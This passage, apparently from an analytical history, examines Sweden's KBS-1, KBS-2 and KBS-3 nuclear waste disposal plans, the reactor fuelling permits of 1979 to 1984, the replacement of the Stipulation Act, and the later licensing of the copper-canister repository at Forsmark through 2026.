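The charge about undrilled rock is more plausible. The critics probably mean the 0.3 square kilometres left over on the consultants' assumptions, which existed as a calculation on a map. Five holes are also very few for a site of this size. Spread evenly over a square kilometre, they would be about 450 metres apart, far enough for a fracture zone 30 metres wide to pass between them. Ka 4 also showed how sharply the rock could change within the site.

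The approved rock may still have been good. Geologists always have to estimate the rock between boreholes, and the good results from most of the holes gave some support to a favourable estimate. Ahlbom and colleagues, who had more experience of other Swedish sites, still thought additional large fracture zones unlikely. SKB paid for their work, which is a reason for some caution, but they openly described failings in the earlier work, including severe time constraints, prototype instruments, no systematic mapping of cracks at the surface and no ground geophysical survey during the main investigation.

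They also suggested many of the studies needed to settle the matter, including new boreholes, trenches across the suspected zones, a three-dimensional map of the cracks, new water tests and a long pumping test to check whether the model correctly predicted the groundwater's response. Much of this was ordinary site investigation that would have taken longer than the four months allowed in 1978–79. The politics therefore lay mainly in the schedule and in the decision to treat an unfinished investigation as sufficient. There is no good evidence that anyone falsified the results.

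### The June 1979 permit and the referendum

In June 1979 Ullsten's Liberal government decided that KBS-1 met the Stipulation Act and permitted the fuelling of Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1. It attached a condition on further research, acknowledging that the work was incomplete, but did not adopt Johansson's cap on waste.

Folkkampanjen regards the approval as a scandal but concedes that it was legal, because the Act left the Government to decide what was safe. The ministers also kept the promise the previous government had made in October by granting the permits once SKI had accepted the rock. But the consultants had the stronger case on whether SKI should have accepted it.

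By then the permits could not take effect at once. On 28 March 1979, the day after SKI gave its opinion, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. The Social Democrats, who had opposed a referendum on nuclear power, backed one within days. Parliament then passed a law that stopped owners from fuelling new reactors until after the referendum, which delayed Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1 even though the waste law no longer did.

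At Rydberg's estimate of one to two million dollars a week, the delay between the June decision and the referendum cost roughly 40 to 80 million dollars, several times what KBS-1 and KBS-2 had cost together. The delay also gave the contractors time to carry out the missing water tests in Ka 4 while the reactors stood empty. The Government could have waited for those results without delaying the reactors any further, although it would still have had to decide what to do about the other uncertainties.

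On 23 March 1980, Sweden voted on three options, all of which would eventually end nuclear power. Lines 1 and 2 allowed 12 reactors to operate for their working lives, while Line 3 opposed new reactors and called for the six already running to close within ten years. *Model or Muddle?* describes the vote as politically manipulated because it offered no clear choice between yes and no. Lines 1 and 2 together received 58 per cent of the vote, and Line 3 received 39 per cent. Parliament decided that all the reactors should close by 2010, and the owners of Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1 could finally load their fuel.

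## KBS-2, KBS-3 and the replacement of the Act in 1984

The permits for Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1 assumed that a French plant would reprocess their fuel. Before either reactor started, the utilities also worked out a way to dispose of spent fuel without reprocessing it. KBS published its second report, KBS-2, on 28 June 1978, while ministers were still considering the applications based on KBS-1. A revised version, KBS-3, followed in May 1983.

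### From reprocessing to direct disposal

KBS-2 began as a second option alongside KBS-1. The Act offered two routes to a permit, and KBS prepared a report for each. Rydberg writes that a design that could accommodate both was desirable because it left the final choice to political institutions. Both plans used a similar transport system, central store and deep repository, but only KBS-1 needed a separate store for waste set in glass.

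The utilities had good reasons to want a choice between reprocessing and direct disposal. KBS wrote that the world's reprocessing plants could take only a small part of the spent fuel that power stations discharged, and that politics, especially in the United States, made the future of reprocessing unclear. Unlike direct disposal, reprocessing required a foreign company to do the work and the American government's permission to ship the fuel.

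The 1980 referendum probably further weakened the case for reprocessing. Recovered plutonium is most useful to a country that expects to keep building reactors, and Sweden had decided to close all its reactors by 2010.

Some experts still preferred reprocessing. The Energy Technology Center at Chalmers, one of the Swedish reviewers of KBS-2, considered direct disposal inferior on several grounds, including cost, space and control of plutonium. Concern about plutonium can support either method, because direct disposal leaves it in the ground, while reprocessing separates it into a form that someone could steal for a weapon.

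### The KBS-2 design

In KBS-2, spent fuel stays at the power station for at least six months and then in the pools of the central store for 40 years. Workers then use remote-controlled equipment to take the fuel assemblies apart, place the rods in a pure copper canister and fill the gaps with lead. Each canister is 4.7 metres long and 80 centimetres across, with walls 20 centimetres thick. It weighs about 20 tonnes, including roughly 15.5 tonnes of copper. Thirteen reactors running for 30 years would fill about 7,000 canisters.

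The repository resembles the one in KBS-1, with parallel tunnels about 500 metres down and a hole in the tunnel floor for each canister. According to Rydberg, the tunnels are 25 metres apart, and the holes are 6 metres apart, 7.7 metres deep and 1.5 metres wide.

KBS replaced the sand mixture around the canister with blocks of highly compacted bentonite, a clay that swells when groundwater enters it and closes the gaps between the canister and the rock. Water then hardly flows through the clay, so dissolved substances can only spread slowly, through the random movement of molecules. The clay also cushions the canister, and KBS thought that clay and canister together could withstand rock movements of a few centimetres.

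The manufacturer ASEA developed an alternative canister made of aluminium oxide, a very hard ceramic. The metal parts of the fuel assemblies, which are less radioactive than the rods, would go into about 1,200 concrete blocks at a depth of 300 metres.

KBS-2 relied much more on its canister than KBS-1 did. KBS expected the copper canister to last more than a million years, compared with the 1,000 years it had assumed for the lead and titanium canister in KBS-1. This made the rock, which had attracted most of the criticism, less important and made copper corrosion the central question.

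### Why KBS expected copper to last

The argument runs as follows:

1. Copper corrodes when an oxidant, a substance that takes electrons from the metal, reaches it. Oxygen is the most familiar oxidant. Sulphide dissolved in the water can also attack copper.
2. Deep Swedish groundwater contains very little oxygen, partly because dissolved iron reacts with it.
3. Little water passes each canister. KBS put the amount at a litre or so a year at most.
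4. Any oxidant in that water has to diffuse through the compacted clay before it reaches the copper.
5. The thick copper, like the lead in KBS-1, stops most of the radiation that could create new oxidants in the water.
6. The supply of oxidants therefore limits how much copper can corrode, however fast the reaction itself might be.

The evidence for the second step was fairly new. Rydberg lists eight groundwater samples that all had a negative redox potential, which means the water tends to remove oxygen rather than supply it. All eight came from just two places, Stripa and Finnsjön.

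Rydberg also calculates how long oxygen in the groundwater would take to dissolve a whole canister. One gram of oxygen can oxidise about 4 grams of copper, so:

*copper lost each year = volume of water × oxygen in each unit of water × 4*

At 0.1 grams of oxygen per cubic metre, 2.3 cubic metres of water a year would remove 0.92 grams of copper a year. At that rate 15 tonnes of copper would last about 16 million years. But the volume of water looks a thousand times too high. Only about 2.3 litres a year would pass through a hole of this size at the flow Rydberg gives elsewhere, 0.2 litres per square metre. The oxygen in that water would remove less than a kilogram of copper in a million years.

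KBS's own estimate was higher, at just under 60 kilograms per canister in a million years, or a layer half a millimetre thick if spread evenly. The difference presumably comes from other oxidants, such as sulphide and the air left in the clay and tunnels at closure. The Swedish Corrosion Institute evaluated the canister for KBS in *Copper as Canister Material for Unreprocessed Nuclear Waste* (1978), which has separate appendices on the amount of oxidants in the repository and on how sulphate, a common salt in groundwater, turns into sulphide.

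Losing half a millimetre evenly would not threaten a wall 200 millimetres thick. But corrosion can also concentrate in small pits, and a single pit through the wall would let water in. KBS estimated that the deepest pit would reach 60 millimetres after a million years, 120 times the average loss but less than a third of the wall's thickness.

The estimate of pit depth was harder to defend than the estimate of total copper loss. The supply of oxidants limits how much copper can dissolve, but it does not determine where on the surface the copper dissolves. The Institute's evaluation included statistics from tests of copper buried in soil. Such tests run for years, so applying their results to a canister requires extrapolating to a period many thousands of times longer.

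The Institute considered it realistic to expect the canisters to last hundreds of thousands of years, less than KBS's "more than 1 million". One expert, G. Wranglén, attached a special statement, the usual way in Sweden to add to or depart from a group's common view. The whole argument assumes that copper does not react with water that contains no oxidant, an assumption researchers later disputed.

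### Doses from a copper repository

KBS based its safety analysis on the Institute's view rather than its own longer estimate. It assumed that the first canisters would fail after 100,000 years and the rest at a steady rate over the next 400,000. With 7,000 canisters, that is about one failure every 57 years. The fuel would then take 500,000 years to dissolve.

As in KBS-1, the highest calculated doses were to people who took all their water from a deep well near the repository. KBS considered a main case and a pessimistic one.

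| Case | Time for water to reach the surface | Highest dose (millirem a year) | In mSv a year | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case, first million years | 3,000 years | 0.5 | 0.005 | 100,000 to 1 million years |
| Main case, later peak | 3,000 years | 11 | 0.11 | 70 million years |
| Pessimistic case | 400 years | 70 | 0.7 | About 1 million years |

The early dose comes mainly from iodine-129, which the rock does not hold back, and the later doses mainly from radium, which forms as uranium decays. KBS argued that because direct disposal leaves the uranium in the repository, the effects after a million years would be roughly the same as those of burying unused uranium fuel.

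The date of 70 million years depends on how strongly uranium sticks to rock. Rydberg estimates that in water without oxygen, uranium moves 23,000 times more slowly than the water, so it takes 69 million years to make a journey that takes the water 3,000. Uranium would move much faster in water containing oxygen, which is one reason the peak comes so much earlier in the pessimistic case.

The lack of oxygen thus protected people by both preserving the copper and slowing the uranium, so an error about the groundwater could weaken both barriers at once. In the pessimistic case, KBS assumed that oxygen would speed up the movement of the waste, but that no canister would fail for 100,000 years. This was inconsistent, though it may not have mattered much, because at a flow of 2.3 litres a year, even water with as much oxygen as a lake (about 10 milligrams per litre) would remove less than 100 kilograms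 of copper in a million years.

The margin in the pessimistic case was small. In the KBS-2 part of its summary, KBS compared the doses with a limit of 100 millirem a year, which the ICRP recommended for people exposed over many years. The highest dose was 70 per cent of that limit. KBS-1 had used the ICRP's limit of 500 millirem. KBS deserves credit for choosing the stricter limit, but applying it to the 13 millirem in KBS-1 reduces the margin for error there from a factor of about 38 to about 8.

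A dose of 70 millirem was also above the 50 millirem at which Swedish authorities might restrict a nuclear power station, and it would double the natural radiation in the parts of Sweden with the least. Few people would receive it, because a single well supplies only a few. For the main case, KBS estimated at most two cancer cases worldwide during the 500 years with the highest doses.

KBS also considered canisters that were defective from the start. Radioactive material from these would begin to reach people after about 3,000 years, but KBS judged that one or a few defective canisters would not change the overall result. It did not present a case in which many canisters failed early for the same reason, such as a fault in the welding method.

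### KBS's reading of "absolutely safe"

KBS accepted that nothing people do is absolutely safe in the strictest sense. It relied on the parliamentary committee's remark that no "draconian" interpretation was intended. It also divided the future into three periods.

KBS regarded the repository as absolutely safe, by any definition, for the first several thousand years. From then until several hundred thousand years had passed, it saw no chance that radioactive substances would reach living things, and still considered the repository absolutely safe. After that, some substances might reach the surface, but KBS thought it was not meaningful to judge effects millions of years away by present-day standards.

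The second of these claims went further than KBS's own calculations. In the same summary, KBS wrote that measurable but harmless amounts of iodine might reach living things after 100,000 years, and that a defective canister could cause doses after 3,000. These releases would not matter if "absolutely safe" meant that doses stayed below a limit, but KBS had claimed that there would be no releases.

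KBS's reluctance to judge the very distant future is easier to defend, since nobody can know whether people will live near the repository or drink from wells. But the Act set no end date, and the largest doses in both cases fell in the period that KBS preferred not to assess.

### The reviewers of KBS-2

According to Rydberg, 22 Swedish and 12 international bodies reviewed KBS-2. The most detailed review Rydberg quotes is the US National Research Council's *A Review of the Swedish KBS-II Plan* (1980). The Council's subcommittee concentrated on whether the copper canister would last and whether Sweden had a suitable site. It did not assess costs, radiation doses or alternative disposal methods, and it relied partly on judgement for its answers.

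The subcommittee expected the canisters to survive for hundreds of thousands of years, and probably more than a million. It considered the seals and filling for the tunnels and shafts adequate but called them "the weakest part" of the plan. It concluded that radioactive substances would not escape at unacceptable rates if the builders did their work well and used a proper site.

The subcommittee was more cautious about the site, writing that the existence of at least one suitable site, "though not conclusively demonstrated, is reasonably assured". The Swedish Government had accepted the rock at Sternö the year before. The two opinions are consistent if "shown" in the Act meant "reasonably assured", which is close to how the majority of SKI's board had read it.

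The US Geological Survey agreed that KBS-2 satisfied the Act but feared that people would probably one day dig up the metals in the repository, a problem that barely featured in the debate over KBS-1. The US Environmental Protection Agency had a similar worry and asked for a more thorough study of what would happen if people did so.

Burying 7,000 canisters would put about 108,000 tonnes of pure copper under a single square kilometre. That could give people a reason to mine there, although KBS had argued that they would have none because the rock was common and contained no valuable minerals. KBS added that people able to mine at such depths would probably be able to detect radioactivity. This is a reasonable answer for an advanced society that has lost its records, but it is less reassuring about people who know what is there and want it anyway.

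The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory called the KBS concept "exceedingly safe" but recommended reprocessing and a ceramic canister. It thought lead poisoning from a dissolving canister would eventually be a larger risk than the radiation. The Chalmers centre listed technical deficiencies in KBS-2 and criticised the dose calculations, but found the concept trustworthy enough to carry out.

These opinions were favourable overall, though several reviewers who accepted the plan objected to important parts of it. The utilities did not need to use the opinions at once. Rydberg reported in September 1981 that KBS was considering whether to publish its final conclusion on KBS-2 or wait until early 1983 for more results. It could wait no longer than that because its parent company had to apply in May 1983 for permission to fuel Forsmark 3 and Oskarshamn 3.

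### What changed in KBS-3

KBS chose to wait and produced a new report. SKBF/KBS's *Final Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel*, known as KBS-3, kept the main features of KBS-2: copper canisters, compacted bentonite and holes in tunnel floors about 500 metres underground. It differed mainly in the canister and the evidence.

| Feature | KBS-2 (June 1978) | KBS-3 (May 1983) |
|---|---|---|
| Copper wall | 200 mm | 100 mm |
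| Filling around the fuel rods | Lead | Lead or copper powder |
| Number of canisters | About 7,000 | About 4,400 |
| Expected canister life | More than 1 million years | More than 1 million years |
| Rock studies | The areas drilled for KBS-1, with more complete data | Newly explored sites |

In the version with copper powder, the manufacturer heats the filled canister under high gas pressure until the powder and the walls form one solid block. The smaller number of canisters presumably reflects both the limits Parliament set after the referendum and changes in how much fuel each canister held.

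Halving the wall's thickness saved a great deal of copper but reduced the margin against pitting. If the deepest pit reached 60 millimetres after a million years, as KBS-2 estimated, it would leave 40 millimetres of copper instead of 140. KBS therefore needed greater confidence in its corrosion estimates than it had needed in 1978. The Swedish Corrosion Institute's reference group completed a follow-up study, *Corrosion resistance of a copper canister for spent nuclear fuel*, in April 1983, a month before KBS-3 appeared.

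### The American review of KBS-3

On 7 June 1983 the Swedish Ministry of Industry invited the National Research Council to examine the new KBS-3 plan. According to the Council's *A Review of the Swedish KBS-3 Plan for Final Storage* (1984), a panel of six was to judge whether the plan's conclusions were valid "on the basis of the evidence submitted", with most attention to the canister, the repository and the movement of radioactive substances through the rock. The panel was also to look for weaknesses, say whether the 1980 findings needed to change, and suggest further research.

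The panel did no research of its own and relied almost entirely on information from KBS. It could check whether the conclusions followed from the data, but it was much less able to find problems KBS had not looked for. On 1 March 1984, the Council wrote to the energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, that the evidence supported the plan's conclusions.

In its final chapter, *Concluding Remarks*, the National Academies panel reduced the case to one question, whether copper would last in a stable repository. It called everything else "incidental" and probably almost irrelevant to human safety. It found the technical work on the canister "beyond reproach", because manufacturers had shown they could make and seal canisters at nearly full scale, and tests under extreme conditions had confirmed the corrosion rates.

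The next table compares the panel's findings with those of the 1980 subcommittee.

| Subject | KBS-2 review, 1980 | KBS-3 review, 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Copper canister | Should last hundreds of thousands of years, probably over a million | Earlier results "abundantly confirmed" |
| Clay around the canister | Fairly convincing | Well tested, but doubts about supply, uniform quality and protection against sudden shocks |
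| Tunnel and shaft seals | Adequate, but the weakest part of the plan | Shown to work in field tests, though not yet in the more permeable places |
| A suitable site | Reasonably assured, not conclusively demonstrated | Convincing that such sites exist, but none fully satisfactory so far |
| Movement of waste after a canister fails | Should stay at acceptable levels | The "most troubling" uncertainties, but unlikely to matter |

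The evidence on the canister and the seals had clearly improved in four years, but there had been less progress on the question of a site. The panel thought three recently explored sites looked promising and expected KBS to find better ones, but it wrote that nobody could use measurements at the surface and in boreholes to deduce accurately how groundwater moves through deep cracks. Critics of the Sternö investigation had said much the same in 1979.

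The panel could accept this uncertainty because it believed the canisters would almost certainly stay intact. If they did, it hardly mattered how quickly water could carry waste through the rock. The reasoning is sound, but it relied heavily on one material. If some unforeseen process destroyed many canisters early, safety would depend on the calculations the panel trusted least. The panel answered that KBS had mostly used cautious assumptions, and that the calculated releases stayed within acceptable limits even in the most extreme scenarios.

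It concluded that Sweden could dispose of the waste with "reasonable assurance of safety for at least one million years". This is a strong endorsement, though "reasonable assurance" is a lower standard than "absolutely safe".

### The choice of reviewers

Opponents of the programme have claimed that the Government left earlier critics out of the later reviews. The number of foreign reviewing bodies fell by nearly half, which gives the claim some support. KBS-1 went to 24 Swedish and 23 foreign bodies, and KBS-2 went to 22 Swedish and 12 foreign bodies.

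The reviewers Rydberg names do not fit the claim well, at least for KBS-2. The US Geological Survey raised concern about groundwater in its reviews of both KBS-1 and KBS-2, and the Chalmers centre openly criticised the whole idea of direct disposal. Reviewers with serious objections therefore took part, although Rydberg does not list Winchester or Abrahamson, two of the foreign professors who had criticised KBS-1, among those who commented on KBS-2.

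The claim is more plausible for the American review of KBS-3. The chairman, Konrad Krauskopf of Stanford University, and one other member had served on the subcommittee that approved KBS-2. The Council had agreed to look for people who already knew the subject, and some continuity was useful because the panel had to compare the two plans. But a third of the panel was partly reviewing its own earlier judgement, and the panel included nobody who had rejected KBS-2.

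This does not show that the Government excluded its critics on purpose. Foreign bodies may have declined, or ministers may have thought that a second report needed fewer opinions. A fair test would compare the full lists of invited reviewers for all three reports with the positions those reviewers had taken earlier. In any case, the reviews would have been more convincing if the ministry had asked at least one known opponent to look for errors in KBS-3.

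### The permits after 1979

The Government licensed all six reactors that faced the full test in section 2, but not all under the same law or on the basis of the same report.

| Reactors | Report | Government permission |
|---|---|---|
| Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1 | KBS-1 | June 1979 |
| Ringhals 4 and Forsmark 2 | KBS-1 | After the 1980 referendum |
| Forsmark 3 and Oskarshamn 3 | KBS-3 | June 1984 |

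No permit was ever based on KBS-2, although it was the first full design for direct disposal and the reviewers had largely accepted it. Rydberg's account is unclear about Ringhals 4, because in one place it counts three reactors that would probably need KBS-2 and in another it names only Forsmark 3 and Oskarshamn 3.

Forsmark 2 was running by September 1981. Rydberg mentions no new geological condition for it, and the detailed history of the Sternö boreholes ends with the delayed water tests in Ka 4 in the autumn of 1979. The Government seems to have treated the rock question as settled once it had accepted Sternö for the first two reactors, even though, on the assumptions of SKI's consultants, the site could not hold the waste from all four. KBS was by then drilling elsewhere under a programme to investigate 10 to 12 sites over five years, but that work was for future planning and was not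 a condition for the permits.

SKB's *R&D Programme 86* confirms that the owners submitted KBS-3 to support their applications for Forsmark 3 and Oskarshamn 3. Parliament changed the law before the Government decided on the applications.

### From the Stipulation Act to the Nuclear Activities Act

The change began in July 1981, when a law made reactor owners responsible for managing and paying for all their radioactive waste, including the low- and medium-level waste that the Stipulation Act did not cover. Owners paid 1 öre into a fund for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, twice the Aka Committee's provisional estimate of 1976. A new state board supervised the fund and regularly reviewed the companies' work. The law applied to every reactor, including older ones that had not been subject to the 1977 test.

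The Nuclear Activities Act (1984:3) came into force in February 1984 and replaced the Stipulation Act and the Atomic Energy Act of 1956. An owner who wanted to fuel a new reactor now had to show a method for handling and disposing of spent fuel and nuclear waste that was acceptable with regard to safety and radiation protection. The owner also had to present a programme for the research still needed.

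| | Stipulation Act, 1977 | Nuclear Activities Act, 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Absolutely safe" | Acceptable with regard to safety and radiation protection |
| What the owner had to show | How and where final storage could take place | A method for handling and final disposal |
| Choice of method | Reprocessing or direct disposal, each with its own conditions | Not fixed in the law |
| Further research | Not required | A programme of the work still needed |

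The new Act still required owners to demonstrate an acceptable method before fuelling a reactor, and a good research programme was not enough without one. However, it lowered the standard of proof and removed the word "where".

There were good reasons for these changes. Nobody had applied "absolutely safe" literally since 1977, and KBS, SKI and Parliament's own committee had all explained why not. The new wording was closer to what reviewers could judge. The Stipulation Act's two fixed routes had tied the law to the options of the 1970s. A single decision was also unsuitable, because KBS did not expect to bury any high-level waste before about 2010. The Stipulation Act required nothing more of an owner once the Government had granted the permit, whereas the new duty to continue research made use of the years before burial.

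The timing is harder to defend. The owners applied in 1983, while the Stipulation Act was in force, and the Government decided in 1984 under an easier test. KBS-3 therefore never had to meet the standard that Parliament had set for these two reactors. It would probably have passed anyway, because KBS-1 had passed with weaker evidence. But changing the test just before the last two decisions made it look as if the state was adjusting it to get the result it wanted.

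Dropping "where" mattered more than dropping "absolutely". The Government had refused the first permits in 1978 because of the rock. In 1984 the American panel wrote that KBS had not yet found a site that was satisfactory in every detail. An opponent could have used that sentence to argue for refusal under the 1977 wording, but the new wording only required the owners to show that the method would work in rock that Sweden probably had.

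"Acceptable" also has no fixed meaning. Like the Stipulation Act, the 1984 Act set no dose limit or time period for disposal, so the decision still depended on how ministers weighed the experts' opinions. The new wording at least made it clear that someone had to make this judgement, while "absolutely safe" had allowed politicians to present it as a scientific finding.

In June 1984 the Social Democratic government, in office since 1982, found the KBS-3 method acceptable in all essentials and permitted the fuelling of Forsmark 3 and Oskarshamn 3. These were the last of the 12 reactors that Parliament allowed after the referendum, so no owner was left to apply for a first load of fuel. From then on, the duty to do research was the part of the waste rules with practical effect, and SKB took the reviewers' comments on KBS-3 into account in its 1986 programme.

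## How the disposal claims of 1977 to 1984 have held up

SKB now plans to bury Sweden's spent fuel at Forsmark, using a revised KBS-3 design. This plan keeps the general idea of deep burial behind several barriers from KBS-1, the basis for four of the six permits, but not KBS-1's waste form, canister or example site.

| Claim | Report | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocess the fuel and bury the waste as glass | KBS-1 | Dropped |
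| A lead and titanium canister lasts 1,000 years | KBS-1 | Dropped with the glass |
| Sternö has enough suitable rock | KBS-1 and the 1979 drilling | Never used; SKB chose Forsmark in 2009 |
| A copper canister in clay lasts more than a million years | KBS-2 and KBS-3 | Kept, with much thinner copper |
| Burial can begin in the 2010s or 2020s | KBS-1 and later plans | Now expected in the mid- or late 2030s |

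### The reprocessing route and the titanium canister

*Model or Muddle?* reports that by 1980 both the nuclear industry and official policy had turned against reprocessing. It cost more than direct disposal, and the United States opposed it. If that date is right, the Stipulation Act let the Government license Ringhals 4 and Forsmark 2 after the 1980 referendum on the basis of a plan that Sweden no longer intended to carry out.

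Some early fuel from Barsebäck and Ringhals went abroad for reprocessing. The Government's licence for the Forsmark repository, Regeringen's *Ansökan om tillstånd enligt lagen (1984:3) om kärnteknisk verksamhet till anläggningar* (2022), records that in 1986 the owners exchanged it for just over 20 tonnes of spent German fuel made from mixed uranium and plutonium. This fuel is in the central store and will go into the repository without further reprocessing. The repository will take about 12,000 tonnes of spent fuel, plus the metal parts of the fuel assemblies, instead of cylinders of glass.

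The lead and titanium canister was dropped along with the glass it was meant to hold. The change of plan also removed the main reason to settle the doubts critics had raised about titanium in 1978. Later events therefore provide little evidence about whether the canister would have lasted 1,000 years.

By dropping reprocessing, Sweden also avoided most of the other long-lived waste that KBS-1 had left aside, but it still has long-lived waste from reactor parts and research, and no licensed place to put it. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM), which took over SKI's work, reviewed the industry's 2025 research programme in *Granskning och utvärdering av Fud-program*. SSM approved of the programme overall but wanted more concrete plans for this waste by 2028.

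### From Sternö to Forsmark

SKB never proposed to build at Sternö. Its search for a site in the 1980s met angry local protests, and it then asked municipalities across the country whether they wanted to find out how a repository might affect them. Eight expressed interest. SKB began detailed investigations near the Forsmark and Oskarshamn power stations in the early 2000s and chose Forsmark in 2009.

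According to a British advisory committee's note, reposted in nuclear-news' *UK's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) visit to Sweden's radioactive waste facilities* (2026), SKB told the visiting committee in September 2026 that by the late 1980s it was clear that Sweden had suitable rock "everywhere". SKB has an obvious interest in this account, but even the late 1980s were several years after the last of the six permits and almost a decade after the Government accepted that the owners had shown suitable rock at Sternö.

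In its fuller investigation at Forsmark, SKB drilled 25 cored boreholes, some of them 1,000 metres deep, and collected about 16 kilometres of core. By comparison, the five holes at Sternö totalled 3.3 kilometres.

The repository has also grown. KBS-2 needed about one square kilometre for 7,000 canisters of spent fuel, or roughly 140 square metres each. At Forsmark, SKB expects the tunnels for 6,000 canisters to extend across about four square kilometres, or nearly 670 square metres each. The builders may leave some of the rock in that area unused. But a site like Sternö, where SKI's consultants found only 0.3 square kilometres of usable rock, would be much too small.

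KBS's general claim that Sweden has suitable rock has therefore held up better than its claim about one peninsula. *Model or Muddle?* reports that SKB preferred Forsmark mainly because its major fractures are farther apart, although most of the experience with copper and clay came from an underground laboratory near Oskarshamn. The environmental group Milkas (2025) still objects that rock containing moving water cannot be a good enough barrier.

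### Thinner copper

The copper canister is the main part SKB has kept from the old designs, but its wall has thinned from 200 millimetres in KBS-2 to 100 in KBS-3 and 50 today. A cast-iron insert has replaced the lead or copper powder around the fuel. The iron gives the canister its strength, so the copper mainly has to resist corrosion. Each canister holds about two tonnes of fuel and weighs about 25 tonnes.

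KBS-2 predicted that the deepest pit after a million years would be 60 millimetres, enough to go through the wall of the present canister. The 1978 calculations therefore cannot support it on their own, and SKB's current safety case needs a lower estimate of pitting.

### Whether water alone corrodes copper

KBS's case for copper depended on the shortage of oxidants in deep groundwater. In 2007 researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, among them Peter Szakálos and Gunnar Hultquist, published results that challenged this argument. They claimed that copper corrodes in water even without dissolved oxygen, by giving up electrons to the water itself and forming hydrogen.

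In the Stockholm account, water is also an oxidant, and the clay around each canister will be full of it. If that account is right, KBS's limit on corrosion no longer applies in its original form.

Both sides agree that some reaction is possible, but they dispute how far it goes. On the conventional view, it stops almost immediately, once a trace of hydrogen has formed. The Stockholm group reported far more hydrogen. In a sealed flask, the hydrogen would still build up and eventually stop the reaction, but in a repository it could escape through the clay and rock, so corrosion might continue for as long as the canister lasted.

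That would not necessarily destroy the canister early. The clay would slow the escape of hydrogen, much as it slows the arrival of sulphide, and this could keep the corrosion rate very low. A safety analysis needs to establish both whether the reaction happens and how fast.

The experiments are hard to interpret because the amounts of hydrogen are so small. Steel equipment can give off hydrogen, and a little leftover oxygen can corrode the copper. Attempts to repeat the work gave conflicting results. A study for the Swedish regulator also found hydrogen, while a group at Uppsala University found none that it could attribute to corroding copper. The Uppsala result supports the conventional view, although SKB paid for it. *Model or Muddle?* describes the controversy as unresolved in June 2014, when SSM was still asking SKB for more information.

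By 2018 the concern had widened from pure water to the conditions in a real repository, where sulphide, heat and radiation act on the copper together. These conditions are harder to reproduce in a laboratory and may matter more, since nobody disputes that sulphide corrodes copper.

In 2026 the evidence is good enough for regulators in Sweden and Finland to accept copper in principle, but some doubts remain about how the canister will behave. The catalogue entry for SKB's *Post-closure safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2022) shows that SKB was still revising its main report on long-term safety in December 2025.

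### Two opinions on the same day

In March 2011, SKB applied to build the repository. The application needed approval under two laws. SSM examined it under the Nuclear Activities Act, and the Land and Environment Court in Nacka, near Stockholm, examined it under the Environmental Code. Both sent their opinions to the Government on 23 January 2018, but their advice differed.

SSM recommended approval, provided that SKB submitted a more detailed safety report before each major step. It found SKB had shown that the method had the potential to meet the long-term safety rules. nonuclear.se's *Nuclear Waste in Sweden* (2019), a critical page that quotes both opinions in English, reports that SSM saw "potential to achieve an acceptable corrosion barrier" with the canister's 50 millimetres of copper.

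The court wrote that it could not find the repository safe in the long term on the existing safety assessment. It would accept the project only if SKB showed that the repository met the Environmental Code despite remaining uncertainty about five effects on the canister:

- corrosion through a reaction with oxygen-free water
- pitting caused by sulphide, which might be worse if water evaporates near the hot canister and leaves salt behind (the "sauna effect")
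- cracking caused by sulphide and mechanical stress together, with the same possible contribution from salt
- hydrogen making the metal brittle
- radiation making the pitting, cracking or brittleness worse.

The court also wanted to know who would be responsible for the repository in the distant future. It noted remaining questions about the rock at Forsmark, which might justify a trial period before settling the safety distances.

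The two bodies agreed that uncertainties remained and disagreed mainly about when SKB had to resolve them. SSM could approve the method in 2018 and examine the details later, because it would review the project again before construction and operation. The court was advising on whether the Government should allow the project at all, so it had more reason to want answers first. *Miljöbalken och strålsäkerheten* (Rubenson 2019), a memo SSM commissioned on the boundary between the two laws, describes them in its subtitle as different procedures with the same goal.

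SKI's board had split over a similar question in 1979. SSM's approach is easier to defend than the board majority's, because SKB cannot bury any fuel until SSM has approved further safety reports. But it works only if SSM is willing to refuse approval late in the project, and refusing becomes more expensive as construction proceeds.

### Approval in 2022 and the permit of 2024

The Government let SKB submit more material on the court's objections, sent that material out for comment, and approved the repository under both laws on 27 January 2022. Unlike the Stipulation Act, the licence requires SSM to approve safety reports in stages: a preliminary one before construction, an updated one before trial operation and a further one before routine operation.

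Greenpeace criticised the approval, accusing the Government of ignoring independent scientists who think the copper may corrode much faster than SKB expects (AFP, *Sweden approves plan to bury nuclear waste*, 2022).

The Land and Environment Court granted the environmental permit on 24 October 2024. The Government had already decided that the project could go ahead, leaving the court to set environmental conditions, so the permit does not mean that the court had changed its mind about copper. On the court's question about responsibility, Nacka tingsrätt (2024), the court's summary of its judgment, explains that the state alone will be liable for environmental damage after the repository closes, and that final closure will need the Government's permission.

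Opponents appealed, but in October 2025 the Supreme Court let the permit stand. Östhammars kommun's *Aktuellt i slutförvarsfrågan* (2026), a progress report from the municipality that includes Forsmark, describes the project's status on 28 April 2026. SKB had broken ground on 15 January 2025 and was preparing the surface site, which it expected to take about two years. It could not start excavating the rock until SSM approved the preliminary safety report, which SKB had filed in January 2025 and SSM was still reviewing. In February 2026, SSM had proposed conditions on further investigations, on adapting the tunnels to the rock and on the use of certain materials.

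### Fifty-six to sixty years

KBS gave only the earliest possible dates for burial, so missing them did not break a promise, but the delay has been long. The next table counts the years from June 1979, when the Government granted the first fuelling permits.

| Event | Date | Years after June 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest burial of high-level waste in KBS's planning | About 2010 | 31 |
| Earliest burial of vitrified waste under KBS-1 | 2020 | 41 |
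| First burial at Forsmark, SKB's estimate | Mid-2030s | About 56 |
| First burial at Forsmark, Vattenfall's estimate | End of the 2030s | About 60 |
| Forsmark repository fully extended | 2080s | More than 100 |

SKB gave the mid-2030s as its target when it received the permit in 2024. Vattenfall, which owns part of SKB through its power stations, puts the start at the end of that decade in *One of the world's first final repositories for spent nuclear fuel*, which leaves more room for delay. SKB expects the underground construction to take just over eight years, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Sweden's SKB awards early contract for repository construction*. If construction began early in 2027, it would finish in about 2035, and any delay in SSM's approval would push that date back.

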